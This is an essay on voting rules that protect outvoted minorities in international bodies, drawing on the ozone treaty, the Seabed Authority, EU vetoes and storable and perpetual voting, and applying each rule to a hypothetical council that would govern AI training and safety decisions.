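A concurrent majority can give a chosen group extra protection without raising the quota for everyone. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, uses one for adjustments, which are decisions to tighten the limits on a listed chemical.

Governments must receive a proposed adjustment to the Montreal Protocol at least six months before the meeting, according to the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. They must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the proposal with two thirds of the votes cast. Originally, the supporters also had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), replaced that test with two majorities, one among developing countries that qualify for special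 treatment and one among all other members. An adjustment binds all members, including those who voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice, under the article quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

Suppose 150 developing and 50 developed countries all vote on an adjustment that needs two thirds of the total and a majority in each group. The developing countries could supply the 134 votes needed for two thirds, but at least 26 developed countries would also have to agree. Any 25 developed countries could therefore block the adjustment, but no single one could. The separate majority among developing countries would add nothing, because any 67 countries can already keep a proposal below two thirds. In this example, the requirement for a majority in each group protects only the smaller and richer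 group, even though it appears to treat both equally.

Members have used the procedure often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and later. Members seem to have adopted all of them by consensus, so nobody knows how a government would react to losing such a vote. The procedure is also narrow. The adjustments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992 bound all members, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records, but controlling a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could make the same distinction by letting members vote to change a compute threshold but requiring ratification before the body could regulate a new kind of system.

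The International Seabed Authority has a more elaborate version. Its current rules come from the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994), which overrides the original Convention on the Law of the Sea where the two conflict. The agreement's annex (United Nations, *A/RES/48/263*) divides most of the Authority's 36-member Council into four chambers. If the Council can't reach consensus, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the votes cast, and a majority in any one chamber can still block it.

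| Who votes | Seats | Votes against that block a decision, if all vote |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Large investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Large exporters of the same minerals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing states in the other 24 seats | 20, for example | 11 |
| The whole Council | 36 | 13 |

The treaty requires only that none of the four blocs votes against a decision, though Forethought describes the rule as if all four had to vote in favour. If the four investors split two to two, the decision can still pass.

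Three investor states can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. A developing state outside the exporters' group would need ten allies in its chamber to do the same, only two fewer than it would need in the full Council. As in the ozone treaty, the separate count most helps small groups whose cooperation the organisation needs.

Thomas Bräuninger, in *When Simple Voting Doesn't Work*, estimated how much the chambers might matter. He used records of the 1970s negotiations to place 150 states on three ten-point scales for how much mining to allow, how much to charge for it and how to share the revenue. He then calculated which policies no coalition in the Council could change under different voting rules. For the 1996 Council, under ordinary voting with 25 of 36 votes needed, these policies lay 5.5 points from the range of the four big consumers' positions. With the chambers,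 the distance fell to 3.7. Requiring each chamber to vote in favour cut it to zero, but made the set of policies that no coalition could change about 100 times as large.

The actual rule probably protects the consumers less than these figures suggest, since Bräuninger assumed that two votes could block a decision in a chamber of four. He also found that the chambers separated states with different views on sharing revenue in the 1990s, but that a change of members had ended this by 2001. An AI treaty that fixed its chambers according to which countries had frontier developers in 2026 could have the same problem within a few years.

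Chambers would also make it harder for an AI council to act. Suppose the 15 members from the earlier example belong to three groups: three states with frontier developers, five that supply chips or host data centres, and seven others. Each member still has a 0.6 probability of favouring a measure. A measure that needs ten votes passes 40 per cent of the time. If a majority in any group can also block it, it passes 27 per cent of the time. Two developer states could then block a decision, while a worried state among the seven would need three others to join it.

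### Vetoes for vital interests

A veto limited to declared vital interests protects a single state while leaving majority voting in place for everything else, but deciding what counts as vital is difficult. In 1966 France ended a seven-month boycott of the European Economic Community's Council after the six members agreed to seek unanimity, within a reasonable time, whenever very important national interests were at stake. France thought that discussion had to continue if they failed to reach unanimity in that time, and the other five disagreed.

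The arrangement, known as the Luxembourg Compromise, worked only when enough other governments respected it. In 1982 Britain claimed a vital interest in farm prices, largely to gain leverage in a dispute over its budget payments, and the others outvoted it anyway. In 1985 West Germany made a similar claim and blocked a cut in grain prices. A persistent minority could not rely on such a veto, since the majority can refuse to recognise the claim.

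The EU's present treaties contain more precise versions of the veto. A government can prevent a qualified-majority vote on foreign policy for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". If talks fail, the Council can pass the matter to the heads of government, who decide by unanimity, so the objecting government can still block the decision. In some areas of criminal law, a government that thinks a proposal would damage fundamental aspects of its justice system can suspend it and send it to the heads of government. If they do not agree within four months, at least nine members can adopt the measure among themselves.

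The criminal law procedure is a better model for a body that has to act, because an objecting state can stay out of a rule without stopping the others from adopting it. It would suit an AI body's decisions on shared research or on how governments use AI in their own courts. But a frontier developer's home state could plausibly claim that almost any limit on training threatens a vital interest. If the other members adopted the limit among themselves, it might not apply to the state with the most dangerous systems.

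### Opting out

The International Health Regulations give states a more general way out. The regulations set out what governments must do about outbreaks of disease, such as reporting them to the World Health Organization (WHO). An amendment adopted by the WHO's assembly binds every member that does not reject it by a deadline, whereas under an ordinary treaty a state that does nothing usually stays free of an amendment. A state can also make a reservation, which rejects part of the text. If a third of the other states object, the assembly can refuse the reservation by majority vote as incompatible with the regulations' purpose.

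In June 2024 the assembly adopted amendments that included a new alert level, the pandemic emergency. Most governments had until 19 July 2025 to reject them. The United States rejected them on 18 July, mainly on grounds of sovereignty, and stayed bound by the older text. The amendments took effect for most other members two months later.

The assembly had adopted the amendments by consensus, so the United States was not rejecting them because it had lost a vote. An earlier US government had itself proposed changes to the regulations in 2022. The opt-out mattered because a new government held different views and could refuse the amendments without delaying anyone else. An opt-out may be worth less to a weak state because, as the whaling dispute showed, a state with a valid objection can still come under pressure to withdraw it.

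A right to leave the organisation altogether protects states in a similar way. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that weak states join international organisations partly because an exit clause insures them against later policy changes. Leaving is much more drastic than rejecting one rule, since the state also gives up the benefits of membership.

Whether other members can tolerate an opt-out depends on who bears the consequences. If a government rejects a common standard for AI in its own schools, its own pupils suffer most of the harm from a mistake. With a rule against a shared catastrophic risk, however, everyone's protection depends on the least careful participant. Suppose each of 15 states has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a global disaster if it follows a safety rule, and a 2 per cent chance if it does not. If all 15 comply, the yearly risk is about 1.5 per cent.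 If one opts out, the risk rises to 3.4 per cent for everybody, including the states that still comply, and if three do, it rises to 7 per cent.

Infectious disease lies between these cases, since a government that reports an outbreak late endangers its neighbours as well as its own people. The older health regulations still required the United States to report outbreaks, so its opt-out removed less protection than rejecting all the rules would have. An AI treaty could similarly limit opt-outs by allowing states to reject additional duties but not a basic set of tests. It could also let a state reject a rule on large training runs as long as the state hosted no such runs.

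Cautious states can adopt stricter rules at home without an opt-out, provided the common rule is a minimum. But those rules would not protect them from a model trained elsewhere. They would need a way to stop other members from training it, which an opt-out cannot give them.

### Who gains when nothing passes?

The main objection to blocking rights is that they protect whoever gains from inaction. A veto protects a state from what the body does, but not from what other states and companies do when the body fails to act.

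Buchanan and Tullock include the harm people suffer without collective action in their comparison, and in *The Rule of Unanimity* they give an example that resembles the AI industry. Several owners impose costs on one another by drilling for oil, and one has more modern equipment than most. He may support a collective limit on drilling, but a simple majority would set the individual quotas and could use them to take away his advantage. A veto would protect him from that, but it would also let him keep drilling while the others argued.

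A blocking minority in an AI body can protect either developers or the people who fear them, depending on whether training is allowed by default. Suppose that the body's council has 15 members and needs ten votes to act, so any six can block a decision. If training is allowed unless the council forbids it, six states with AI industries can stop a safety rule that the other nine want, and training continues. If large training runs need the council's approval, six worried states can refuse a licence that the other nine want to grant, and the run does not start. The vetoes in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also protect people who fear developers.

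The Seabed Authority uses both defaults. If its Legal and Technical Commission does not recommend a mining plan, the Council can still approve it under the ordinary rule, which requires two thirds of the votes and no chamber against. If the commission does recommend the plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the votes, including a majority in every chamber, are against it. Normally the plan also counts as approved if the Council takes no decision within 60 days. With all members voting, opponents of a recommended plan would need 24 votes, and two investor states could still save it by splitting their chamber evenly. The commission decides by simple majority, and its recommendation determines which side can block. An AI body that gave a technical committee a similar role would give whoever controlled that committee much of the council's power.

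Neither default is neutral, so treaty drafters have to decide which mistakes they would rather make. The case for requiring approval is good for the most dangerous runs, because nobody can recall a model that has spread. It is weaker for systems with modest risks, where a refusal could delay a medical advance for years and six states might refuse mainly to hold back a competitor.

### Protecting minorities that are already powerful

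In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt trace many limits on majorities to bargains with powerful people who could have blocked the transition to democracy. Chile's outgoing military government, for example, secured nine appointed senators. In the first election after the dictatorship, the centre-left won 55 per cent of the vote and 22 of the 39 elected Senate seats, but the appointed senators gave the other side a majority.

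Levitsky and Ziblatt would limit majorities only to protect individual rights and the democratic process. By analogy, an AI body should prevent the majority from taking away a member's vote or threatening its basic security, but it should not give the states where frontier developers are based a permanent veto over safety tests. The analogy is imperfect because a majority of governments lacks the claim to rule that a majority of equal citizens has.

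The economist Barry Weingast argues that protecting the powerful keeps them from destroying the system. Chilean landowners, for example, supported the 1973 coup because they feared for their property under an elected socialist government. Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that many countries have removed such protections safely. Norway abolished the extra representation of rural areas in 1952 and its upper chamber in 2009, and remains one of the most stable democracies. Levitsky and Ziblatt think that welfare states, strong conservative parties and the freedom to move money abroad have made the rich less afraid of electoral defeat.

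Weingast's argument is stronger for an AI body than for modern Norway. The United States and China could seriously weaken an AI treaty by leaving it, and as a minority they would have little of the reassurance that Norwegian conservatives get from regularly winning elections. Moving resources abroad, one of the safety valves that Levitsky and Ziblatt describe, would also be harmful here. When investors move their money abroad, a tax law still applies to everyone else, but a developer that moves its training runs abroad can defeat the purpose of a safety rule. A body may therefore have to offer powerful states some protection to keep them in, whether or not they deserve it.

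Such protection should at least be temporary. South Africa's guarantee of cabinet seats for minority parties after apartheid was designed to be temporary, but the equal representation of states in the US Senate has outlived most of the interests it originally protected. An AI treaty could give frontier states a separate chamber for five years. The chamber would then lapse unless majorities in the other groups renewed it. If renewal were automatic unless the frontier states objected, the chamber would become permanent.

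### Deadlines and the cost of delay

A veto that expires gives a minority time to persuade or bargain without letting it block a decision forever. Britain's House of Lords lost its absolute veto over most legislation in 1911 but could still delay a bill for about two years, which Parliament later reduced to one. Intelsat's extra voting requirement fell after only 60 days.

The more a delay harms a fixed majority, the more leverage the power to impose it gives the minority. A 60-day wait gives six states almost no leverage over nine that want a new reporting form, but it lets the six defeat a proposal to halt a training run that will finish in 50 days. An objection should therefore suspend whichever step would be harder to undo. If six states objected to a licence, the run would wait for 60 days. If they objected to a halt, the halt would still take effect at once, but it would lapse after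 60 days unless the council confirmed it. This would favour caution, so developers' home states might reasonably ask for compensation when a halt proved unnecessary.

Measures, like vetoes, can be set to expire. A state that would never accept a permanent cap on training might accept one for a year, knowing that the cap's supporters would then have to find ten votes again. But a fixed bloc with enough votes can renew the cap every year without listening to anyone else. If the cap had passed with exactly ten votes, a change of government in one supporting state could end it at the next renewal, however dangerous uncapped training had become.

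A deadline works only if missing it has a definite consequence. Under the 1994 seabed agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can require the Council to finish its mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, the agreement provides for provisional approval of a pending application under existing principles. Nauru invoked the two-year deadline in 2021, and it passed in July 2023 with the rules unfinished. No application was pending, so the fallback did not apply.

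The available delays are long compared with recent changes in AI:

| Procedure | Time it takes |
|---|---|
| Seabed Council, recommended mining plan | Normally up to 60 days, then automatic approval |
| EU criminal law, suspended proposal | Up to 4 months, then at least nine states may go ahead |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | At least 6 months' notice, then normally 6 months before it takes effect |
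| Health regulations, 2024 amendments | More than 15 months from adoption to effect |

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity risk, its first launch to receive that label, according to the company's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the more serious "Critical" level, as it reported in *Path to Astra*. If governments had proposed a new limit on the day of the February launch and followed the ozone treaty's timetable, they would barely have reached a vote by the time Astra was classified, and the limit would have taken effect around February 2027.

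This is one company's assessment in one field, and the earlier label was a precaution, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI in general becomes more dangerous. It does suggest that a year of notice and waiting would be too long for decisions about particular models. A year might be acceptable for changes to the voting rules or the division of revenue, where giving a minority time matters more than acting quickly.

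A council could avoid much of the delay by agreeing general rules in advance. If it had already decided that no developer may release a model above a certain level of cyber capability without specified safeguards, it would not need a new vote for each model. Buchanan and Tullock also expect people to accept lower voting thresholds for general rules than for decisions that single someone out, because a general rule leaves less room for exploitation. But someone would still have to judge whether a particular model was above that level, and a fixed majority could use that judgement against one country's developers.

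## Can a persistent minority be given its turn to win?

In a council of 15, blocking rights can help six states preserve the default against a fixed bloc of nine, but they never get the six a change they want. Other rules share out wins across a series of decisions, which Saunders thinks fairness requires. The minority might choose which decisions it wins, or a formula, a lottery or a bargain with the majority might determine them.

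### Saving votes for what matters most

The economist Alessandra Casella devised storable votes, a rule that lets members save votes on matters they care little about and cast several at once on others. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) examines how the rule would affect a minority that otherwise always loses.

In their opening example, 55 people disagree with 45 others on three issues. Each member of the larger group values a win at 3 units on the first issue, 2 on the second and 1 on the third, while each member of the smaller group values them at 1, 2 and 3. If the larger group wins all three, the total benefit is 330 units. If the smaller group wins the third issue instead, the larger group loses 55 units and the smaller one gains 135, so the total rises to 410. Adding the two groups' units together makes sense only if a unit is worth the same to both,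 which is a strong assumption to make about people, and even more so about states.

Now suppose the council of 15 has two decisions to make. Each member must cast one vote on each decision and has two bonus votes to use freely. The majority of nine and the minority of six each put all their bonus votes on the decision they care about more. If that is the same decision, the nine win it by 27 votes to 18 and win the other by 9 to 6. If their priorities differ, the six win their favourite by 18 to 9 and lose the other by 27 to 6. If priorities differ half the time, the six win a quarter of all decisions, and only those that they prioritise and the nine do not.

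The rule helps less when the minority is smaller. Ten members facing five could spread their 40 votes evenly, with 20 on each decision, and the five could put at most 15 on either one. With two decisions and two bonus votes each, a united majority can win both if it is more than one and a half times the size of the minority. A longer series helps the minority, because the majority has to spread its votes more thinly. Casella and colleagues prove that even a minority of one has some chance of winning if there are enough decisions and enough bonus votes.

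They tested the rule on 167 students at three American universities. Most committees had three members in the majority and two in the minority, and each student learned from a computer how much money a win would be worth. When everyone on the same side had the same amount at stake, the minority won between 20 and 25 per cent of the votes, and its members earned 33 to 45 per cent as much as majority members. When stakes differed within each side, the minority won only about 15 per cent of the votes in committees of this size. Under simple majority rule, the minority would have won nothing in either case.

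Storable votes had a mixed effect on total earnings. On a scale where random choices score zero and the best possible choices score 100, they scored about 2 points higher than majority rule when all members of a side had the same stakes, and almost 10 points lower when their stakes differed. The students often departed from the theoretically best strategy, but they usually cast more votes when more money was at stake, and this seems to have been enough for the rule to work roughly as the theory predicted.

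There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) used data from student elections at Columbia University to estimate that, with a bonus vote, a minority with especially strong preferences would have had a 15 to 30 per cent chance of winning at least one contest. Cumulative voting, a related rule, lets a voter give several votes to one candidate. American courts have recommended it for some local elections in which minorities lacked fair representation. Governments, though, would be bargaining over much larger stakes, often without knowing which decisions would come next.

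### Paying for each win

A minority can waste its storable votes by misjudging when to use them. Perpetual voting avoids this problem by adjusting members' weights automatically. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) proposed several rules that give more weight in the next decision to members who lost earlier ones.

Under the Perpetual Consensus rule, every member starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. The rule then adds 1 to every member's weight and subtracts a total equal to the number of members from the winning option's supporters, in equal shares. With 15 members and nine winners, it would subtract 15/9 from each winner. A member whose weight has fallen to zero or below has no influence on the next decision, and the rule subtracts nothing from it if its side wins.

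If the nine (A) and the six (B) disagree on everything, their total weights change as follows:

| Decision | Weight of A | Weight of B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | B |
| 3 | 12 | 3 | A |
| 4 | 6 | 9 | B |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | A |

After the first decision, for example, the nine gain 9 and lose 15, leaving them with 3, and the six gain 6, giving them 12. After the fifth, the weights return to 9 and 6 and the cycle repeats. The nine win three decisions out of five and the six win two, in exact proportion to their numbers.

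Lackner and Maly (2021), in *Perpetual Voting*, examined simpler rules that only raise the weight of voters who lose or only lower the weight of voters who win. Neither kind can guarantee that a losing streak will ever end. A rule that counts only losses also fails to give fixed blocs their proportional share.

### What the formulas guarantee

Perpetual Consensus limits losing streaks, but the proven limit is high. For *n* members, it is (*n*² + 3*n*)/4 decisions. In a council of 15, a member could lose at most 67 decisions in a row, which would take more than six years at ten disputed decisions a year. A fixed bloc of six would never lose more than two in a row. The long streaks, if they can happen at all, would affect a state whose allies keep changing.

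Members could shorten the wait by taking turns to decide alone, so that nobody would lose more than 14 times in a row. Lackner and Maly consider this unacceptable because each decision would ignore all but one member.

Guarantees for groups are more relevant to persistent minorities. Lackner and Maly show that Perpetual Consensus never gives a fixed bloc more wins than its proportional share, rounded up. With three or more blocs, it can give one of them fewer wins than its share, rounded down. This cannot happen with two blocs, because the limit on one bloc's wins leaves the rest to the other.

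Real alliances are less tidy, so Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, studied guarantees for any group that happens to agree. Under the basic version, a group that makes up 40 per cent of voters and agrees on every decision should get its way at least 40 per cent of the time. Six members out of 15 would therefore be entitled to at least eight wins over 20 decisions. A stronger version also covers groups that agree only some of the time. If the six agreed on just ten of the 20 decisions, they would be entitled to at least four wins.

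The guarantees differ in how they count a group's wins. The weaker ones count any decision that pleases at least one member, so the eight wins could be spread among the six members and leave each with very few. The stronger ones require at least one member to get all the wins the group is entitled to. Chandak and colleagues found a rule that satisfies the weaker kind of guarantee when decisions are taken one at a time. The strongest guarantee they consider requires knowing everyone's preferences on all the decisions in advance. An AI body could not know next year's disputes, but it could collect a year's routine decisions and settle them together.

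No rule can guarantee every individual voter a fair share. In a simple version of Lackner's proof, eight voters make three yes-or-no decisions, and each voter holds a different one of the eight possible combinations of views. Whatever the group decides, one voter will disagree with all three results, although half the voters share her view on each decision. A state with an unusual mixture of views could be in this position even under a rule that treats every cohesive group fairly.

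Proportionality can also reduce the total number of wins, as it did in Saunders's example of eight people. Teh (2026), in *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, compared proportionality with choosing the most popular option every time. The loss becomes negligible as the number of decisions grows under the weakest guarantee, which is that a large enough group wins at least once, but it can remain substantial under stronger guarantees. These results describe worst cases and ignore how strongly each side feels.

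A losing state might also want to check that the rule had worked. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2025) shows that checking a series of decisions is harder than checking the election of a committee. This would hardly matter in a council of 15, where a computer could check all 32,767 possible groups of members, but a body with 193 members has far too many groups to check one by one.

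### Drawing one ballot

Lottery voting, which Saunders describes, decides by drawing one ballot at random and needs no record of past wins. The legal scholar Akhil Amar proposed it in 1984 as a way to elect legislators.

A group's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots, so the six would have a 40 per cent chance each time. Over five decisions they could expect two wins, as under Perpetual Consensus, but they would have an 8 per cent chance of winning none and a 32 per cent chance of winning three or more. Members would have no reason to vote for anything but their first choice, since a ballot matters only if it is drawn.

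Lackner tested a similar rule, in which voters narrow down the options in a random order. He simulated 20 voters, split into groups of 14 and six, who made 20 decisions with five options each. Over 10,000 simulations, the random rule gave voters their fair share less reliably than most of the perpetual rules. Lackner concludes that random rules are a poor substitute when the series of decisions is short. A government might also struggle to explain to its parliament that it had lost a training licence in a random draw, even if it had agreed to the odds.

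### Trading votes and package deals

Governments already share out wins by bargaining, without any formula. One state may support another's candidate in return for help with a budget request, or negotiators may combine many issues into a package that members accept or reject as a whole. Each state can then give way on what matters less to it. Bargaining works best when majorities shift from one issue to the next.

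Vote trading does little for a persistent minority because, as Casella and colleagues point out, a majority that already wins every vote gains nothing from trading. In the council of 15, the minority of six could still offer the majority of nine something other than votes, such as money or cooperation with inspections. The six states' votes would also become valuable if a proposal needed ten votes to pass, but the nine would then need only one of them. The nine would probably make a deal with whichever state asked for least and give the other five nothing.

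Deals can also exclude weaker countries altogether. For decades, an informal understanding reserved the top job at the IMF for a European and the top job at the World Bank for an American.

A state that gives way today in return for a later favour needs some assurance that it will get the favour. In the trade talks that created the WTO, developing countries accepted stricter rules on patents and copyright, partly in exchange for an end to rich countries' quotas on clothing. Most of the new rules applied to developing countries from 2000, but rich importers kept many of their quotas until the end of 2004. Perpetual voting would be more dependable in this respect, because a loser's extra weight in later votes does not depend on the winner's goodwill.

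### Ways to game the rules

Any rule that rewards past restraint gives members a reason to hoard voting power. Suppose each member received one vote per decision and could save as many as it liked. Six states that saved their votes from nine decisions could cast 60 on the tenth, against 9 from the nine states that had voted normally. Those nine could protect themselves only by saving votes too. Limiting how many votes a member can save, or making saved votes expire, would reduce the problem. Perpetual Consensus has a similar weakness if absent members keep gaining weight. A state that stayed away from ten decisions would return with a weight of 11. Lackner leaves open how such rules should treat members who abstain or join late.

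Members can also misstate what they want. Suppose all 15 members favour a new reporting form, but six pretend to oppose it. The other nine pass the form, and Perpetual Consensus then lowers their combined weight to 3 and raises that of the six to 12. The six then win the next real dispute, which they would have lost if they had been honest. If both sides tried this at once, the council would reject a form that everybody wanted.

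Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, studied this kind of manipulation in two large families of rules. Every rule was vulnerable except the one that picks the most popular option each time. But under many of the rules that settle issues one by one, the manipulator could win less often than by voting honestly, because changing one result also changes how much weight each voter has later. In their simulations the manipulation helped more often than it hurt, but the risk was significant. That risk may deter a government less than it would a private voter, since diplomats often have a good idea of how others will vote.

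The chair, or whoever else controls the agenda, may have the best opportunities for manipulation. With two fixed blocs, the six predictably win the second and fourth decisions of each cycle, so a chair allied with the nine could schedule trivial matters for those decisions. The six would receive their exact share of wins but gain nothing of value. Under storable votes, they could save their votes for a subject they cared about, but the chair could then divide that subject into five decisions and force them to spread their saved votes. A lottery is harder to manipulate by changing the order of decisions, because nobody knows in advance who will win which one.

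Even unanimous decisions can affect later results under Perpetual Consensus. Lackner states that they do not, which is true as long as every member has some weight, since each gains 1 and loses 1. But under the rule as he defines it, members without any weight lose nothing. In the example, the six have no weight left after the fourth decision. If the chair then added a unanimous item, the whole deduction would fall on the nine, and the weights would return to 9 and 6. The nine would lose as much weight as if they had won a contested decision, even though everyone wanted the item. The body could prevent this by leaving unanimous decisions out of the calculation.

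### Which AI decisions could states take turns on?

Bodies of states have hardly tried any of the formal rules. The evidence for them consists mostly of proofs, simulations and experiments with students. Governments do take turns in simpler ways, as when the presidency of the EU's Council passes to another member every six months. An AI body could start with decisions where a later win can make up for a loss:

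| Decision | Can a later win make up for a loss? | A rule that might suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Sites for shared computing centres | Yes, if the body plans several | Perpetual voting or a package deal |
| Spending priorities | Yes, in the next budget | Storable votes or proportional shares |
| Senior appointments | Partly, once a term ends | Turns, or a package of several posts |
| Computing time and licence revenue | Yes | Proportional shares or storable votes |
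| Release of model weights to members | No | A fixed quota |
| Safety thresholds and risky training runs | No, if the harm could be permanent | A fixed quota, with a cautious default |

Sites are a good case for taking turns because a data centre can't be divided between countries. If the body planned five centres, the nine could choose three sites and the six could choose two. Money is easier, since the council can divide it without anyone having to lose. Lackner et al., in *Fairness in Long-Term Participatory Budgeting*, propose judging a series of public budgets partly by whether different groups fare equally well in the long run. On that view, a region that gets little computing time this year has no serious complaint if later budgets make up for it, though it may have one if its universities lose their best researchers in the meantime.

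Taking turns is harder with appointments. If the director served for four years and the blocs alternated, the six would wait four years for their first director, who could then shape the organisation's inspections and technical advice. Filling several posts as a package would give both sides some influence at once.

Taking turns on safety would be a mistake. Suppose nine states consider a training run reckless and six want to allow it. Under Perpetual Consensus, the nine would win the first vote and refuse the licence. The developer could apply again, and the six would win the second vote. The earlier refusal would then have no effect, because the model would exist. Lottery voting has the same problem in a more extreme form. A single state that wanted to license a reckless run would have a 1 in 15 chance in each draw, and about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 draws.

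This imbalance also hurts a cautious minority. If nine states wanted to license five runs and six states opposed them all, the six could use their two wins to block two of them. The other three would go ahead, and developers might resubmit the two blocked runs. The six would have had their fair share of wins without getting the safety they wanted. Taking turns on a compute threshold would be no better, since developers could wait for the years when it was high.

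The states could seek a fairer result by compromising on the number, but averaging their proposals would reward exaggeration. If nine states wanted a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and six wanted 10<sup>27</sup>, averaging the exponents would give 10<sup>25.8</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The six could raise that average by pretending to want 10<sup>35</sup>. Taking the median would remove the reward for exaggerating, but it would give the nine what they wanted. A threshold between the two proposals might also be too high to prevent a disaster and still too low for the states that wanted more freedom.

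Lackner's related warning about perpetual voting is that the case for giving everyone fair influence may not hold for high-stakes political decisions, especially if some voters have extreme views that would harm others. Fear of a safety rule is not in itself extreme, but other states could reasonably refuse to give a minority its turn when the result might kill people in every country.

### Who would sort the decisions?

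If the body used different rules for different classes of decision, members would argue about which class each proposal belonged to. The UN General Assembly has had this problem. Under the UN Charter, important questions need two thirds of the votes, but a simple majority can add new categories to the list. In 1961 the Assembly voted that any change in who represented China was an important question. In 1970 a proposal to give the seat to the government in Beijing received 51 votes to 49 but failed because it needed two thirds. A year later, the Assembly rejected the motion to treat the matter as an important question by 59 votes to 55, and Beijing then won the seat by 76 to 35.

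In the Security Council, the permanent members have had more control over deciding which matters are procedural. Their veto does not apply to procedural matters, but in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a motion to treat an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia as procedural. A fixed majority can therefore abuse the power to classify matters if a simple majority holds it, and so can a single state with a veto.

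An AI treaty could reduce disputes by listing the classes in advance. It might classify training licences, compute thresholds and the release of weights as safety decisions, whatever the council calls them. No list would cover everything. A budget vote that halves the number of inspectors affects safety, and so does the choice of who leads them. If the six could win such votes when their turn came, they could weaken a rule they had no power to repeal.

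Members could instead have a limited right to move a proposal into the safety class. If each could do this twice a year, a state would have to save its requests for what mattered most, as it would with storable votes. But six states acting together would have 12 requests a year, perhaps enough to cover every serious dispute. Requiring three states to join in each request would cut that to four. The majority and the minority might still disagree about whether an issue was dangerous or ordinary, so the treaty would also need to name someone outside both groups to decide.

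## How could an outvoted member challenge a binding decision?

Whoever settles disputes about what counts as a safety decision could also hear other complaints against the majority. Unlike a state whose turn it is to win, a state that complains gets its way only if it can show that the decision was wrong by a standard the majority also accepts.

### Voting and contesting

Philip Pettit distinguished these two kinds of control in *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), and applied the idea to international bodies in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002). He thinks democracy should make governments act on public reasons, which are considerations that everyone in a debate accepts as relevant, even if they weigh them differently. A government can fail by overlooking a policy that public reasons support (which Pettit calls a false negative) or by adopting a policy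 that serves only one section of society (a false positive).

Elections help with false negatives, because candidates compete to find policies that people will support. They do much less about false positives, since the section of society that benefits from such a policy may be the majority. Pettit would therefore let people challenge a decision before someone impartial. He compares voters to a newspaper's writers and challengers to its editors. Voters act together, so a group that is always outnumbered achieves nothing by voting. But a single person can lodge a complaint, and its merits don't depend on how many others agree.

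The right to contest a decision protects a minority from biased decisions much better than from honest disagreement. Suppose that nine members of a 15-member AI council vote to inspect data centres only in the other six. The six could challenge the decision by asking why the nine's own data centres are exempt, and the nine would need a reason other than their own convenience. If the inspections covered all 15 members, and the six objected only because they thought the risk too small to justify them, a challenge would probably fail.

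A right to challenge decisions also protects some minorities better than others. If the council licenses a reckless training run, worried states can challenge the licence. If it declines to adopt a safety rule, the error is in Pettit's terms a false negative, a failure to adopt a policy that serves the common interest. Pettit relies mainly on elections and public pressure to correct false negatives, and elections do little for a state that is always outvoted.

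Pettit names three preconditions for effective challenges: shared reasons to argue from, openness about what the institution decides and why, and enough trust in whoever hears the complaint. He is optimistic that international bodies can meet them, because governments can write an institution's mandate and insist on transparency, and they are fewer and more powerful than the citizens who try to control a state. But he limits this claim to institutions that no country or group of countries dominates. A fixed majority dominates its council, so the minority could not rely on the council to supply fair judges.

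### Is a hearing worth anything without power?

A majority can listen to a complaint and then carry on as before. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, reports the political theorist John McCormick's objection that Pettit's institutions are too weak to hold anyone to account. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, object similarly to ethics reviews of AI research with military uses. They argue that the paperwork can let people at an institution feel they have done their duty without changing any decision, and they want reviewers to have a veto. In their toy model, responsibility spread over six organisations is about 13 per cent enforceable without a veto and fully enforceable with one. They assume the second figure, so the model illustrates their argument but does not support it.

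On Pettit's account, a challenger needs more than a hearing. There must be "some prospect of success", and a decision that fails the test should be amended or rejected. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) adds that the people who hear a complaint must be separate from those who made the decision. Otherwise they would not really test the decision, and complainants would have no confidence in them.

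He also argues that the possibility of a challenge affects decisions even when nobody brings one. A newspaper editor who rarely rejects an article still influences what reporters submit, because they know what she would reject. Similarly, a council that expected to lose a review might drop a biased rule before voting on it. This is plausible but hard to verify, because a majority whose decisions are never overturned may have become careful or may have learned that the reviewers won't overturn them.

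Pettit would not give minorities a veto. Hobbs also describes a proposal by the political theorist Dirk Jörke that goes further than Pettit's but still falls short of a veto. An assembly drawn by lot from disadvantaged citizens could call a referendum on a law that would reshape society, and a vote against the law would postpone it while parliament reconsidered. Hobbs finds the proposal unpersuasive because the same assembly would decide which laws qualified for a referendum.

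Other critics worry that challenges could be too effective. Hobbs cites the argument that many opportunities to object slow decisions and favour existing policy, which hurts minorities that want change. Objecting also takes time and expertise, which marginalised groups often lack. Among states, the United States could send a large legal team to every hearing, but Paraguay could not. Since 2001, an independent centre in Geneva has offered subsidised legal help to the WTO's poorer members, and an AI body would need something similar, with engineers as well as lawyers.

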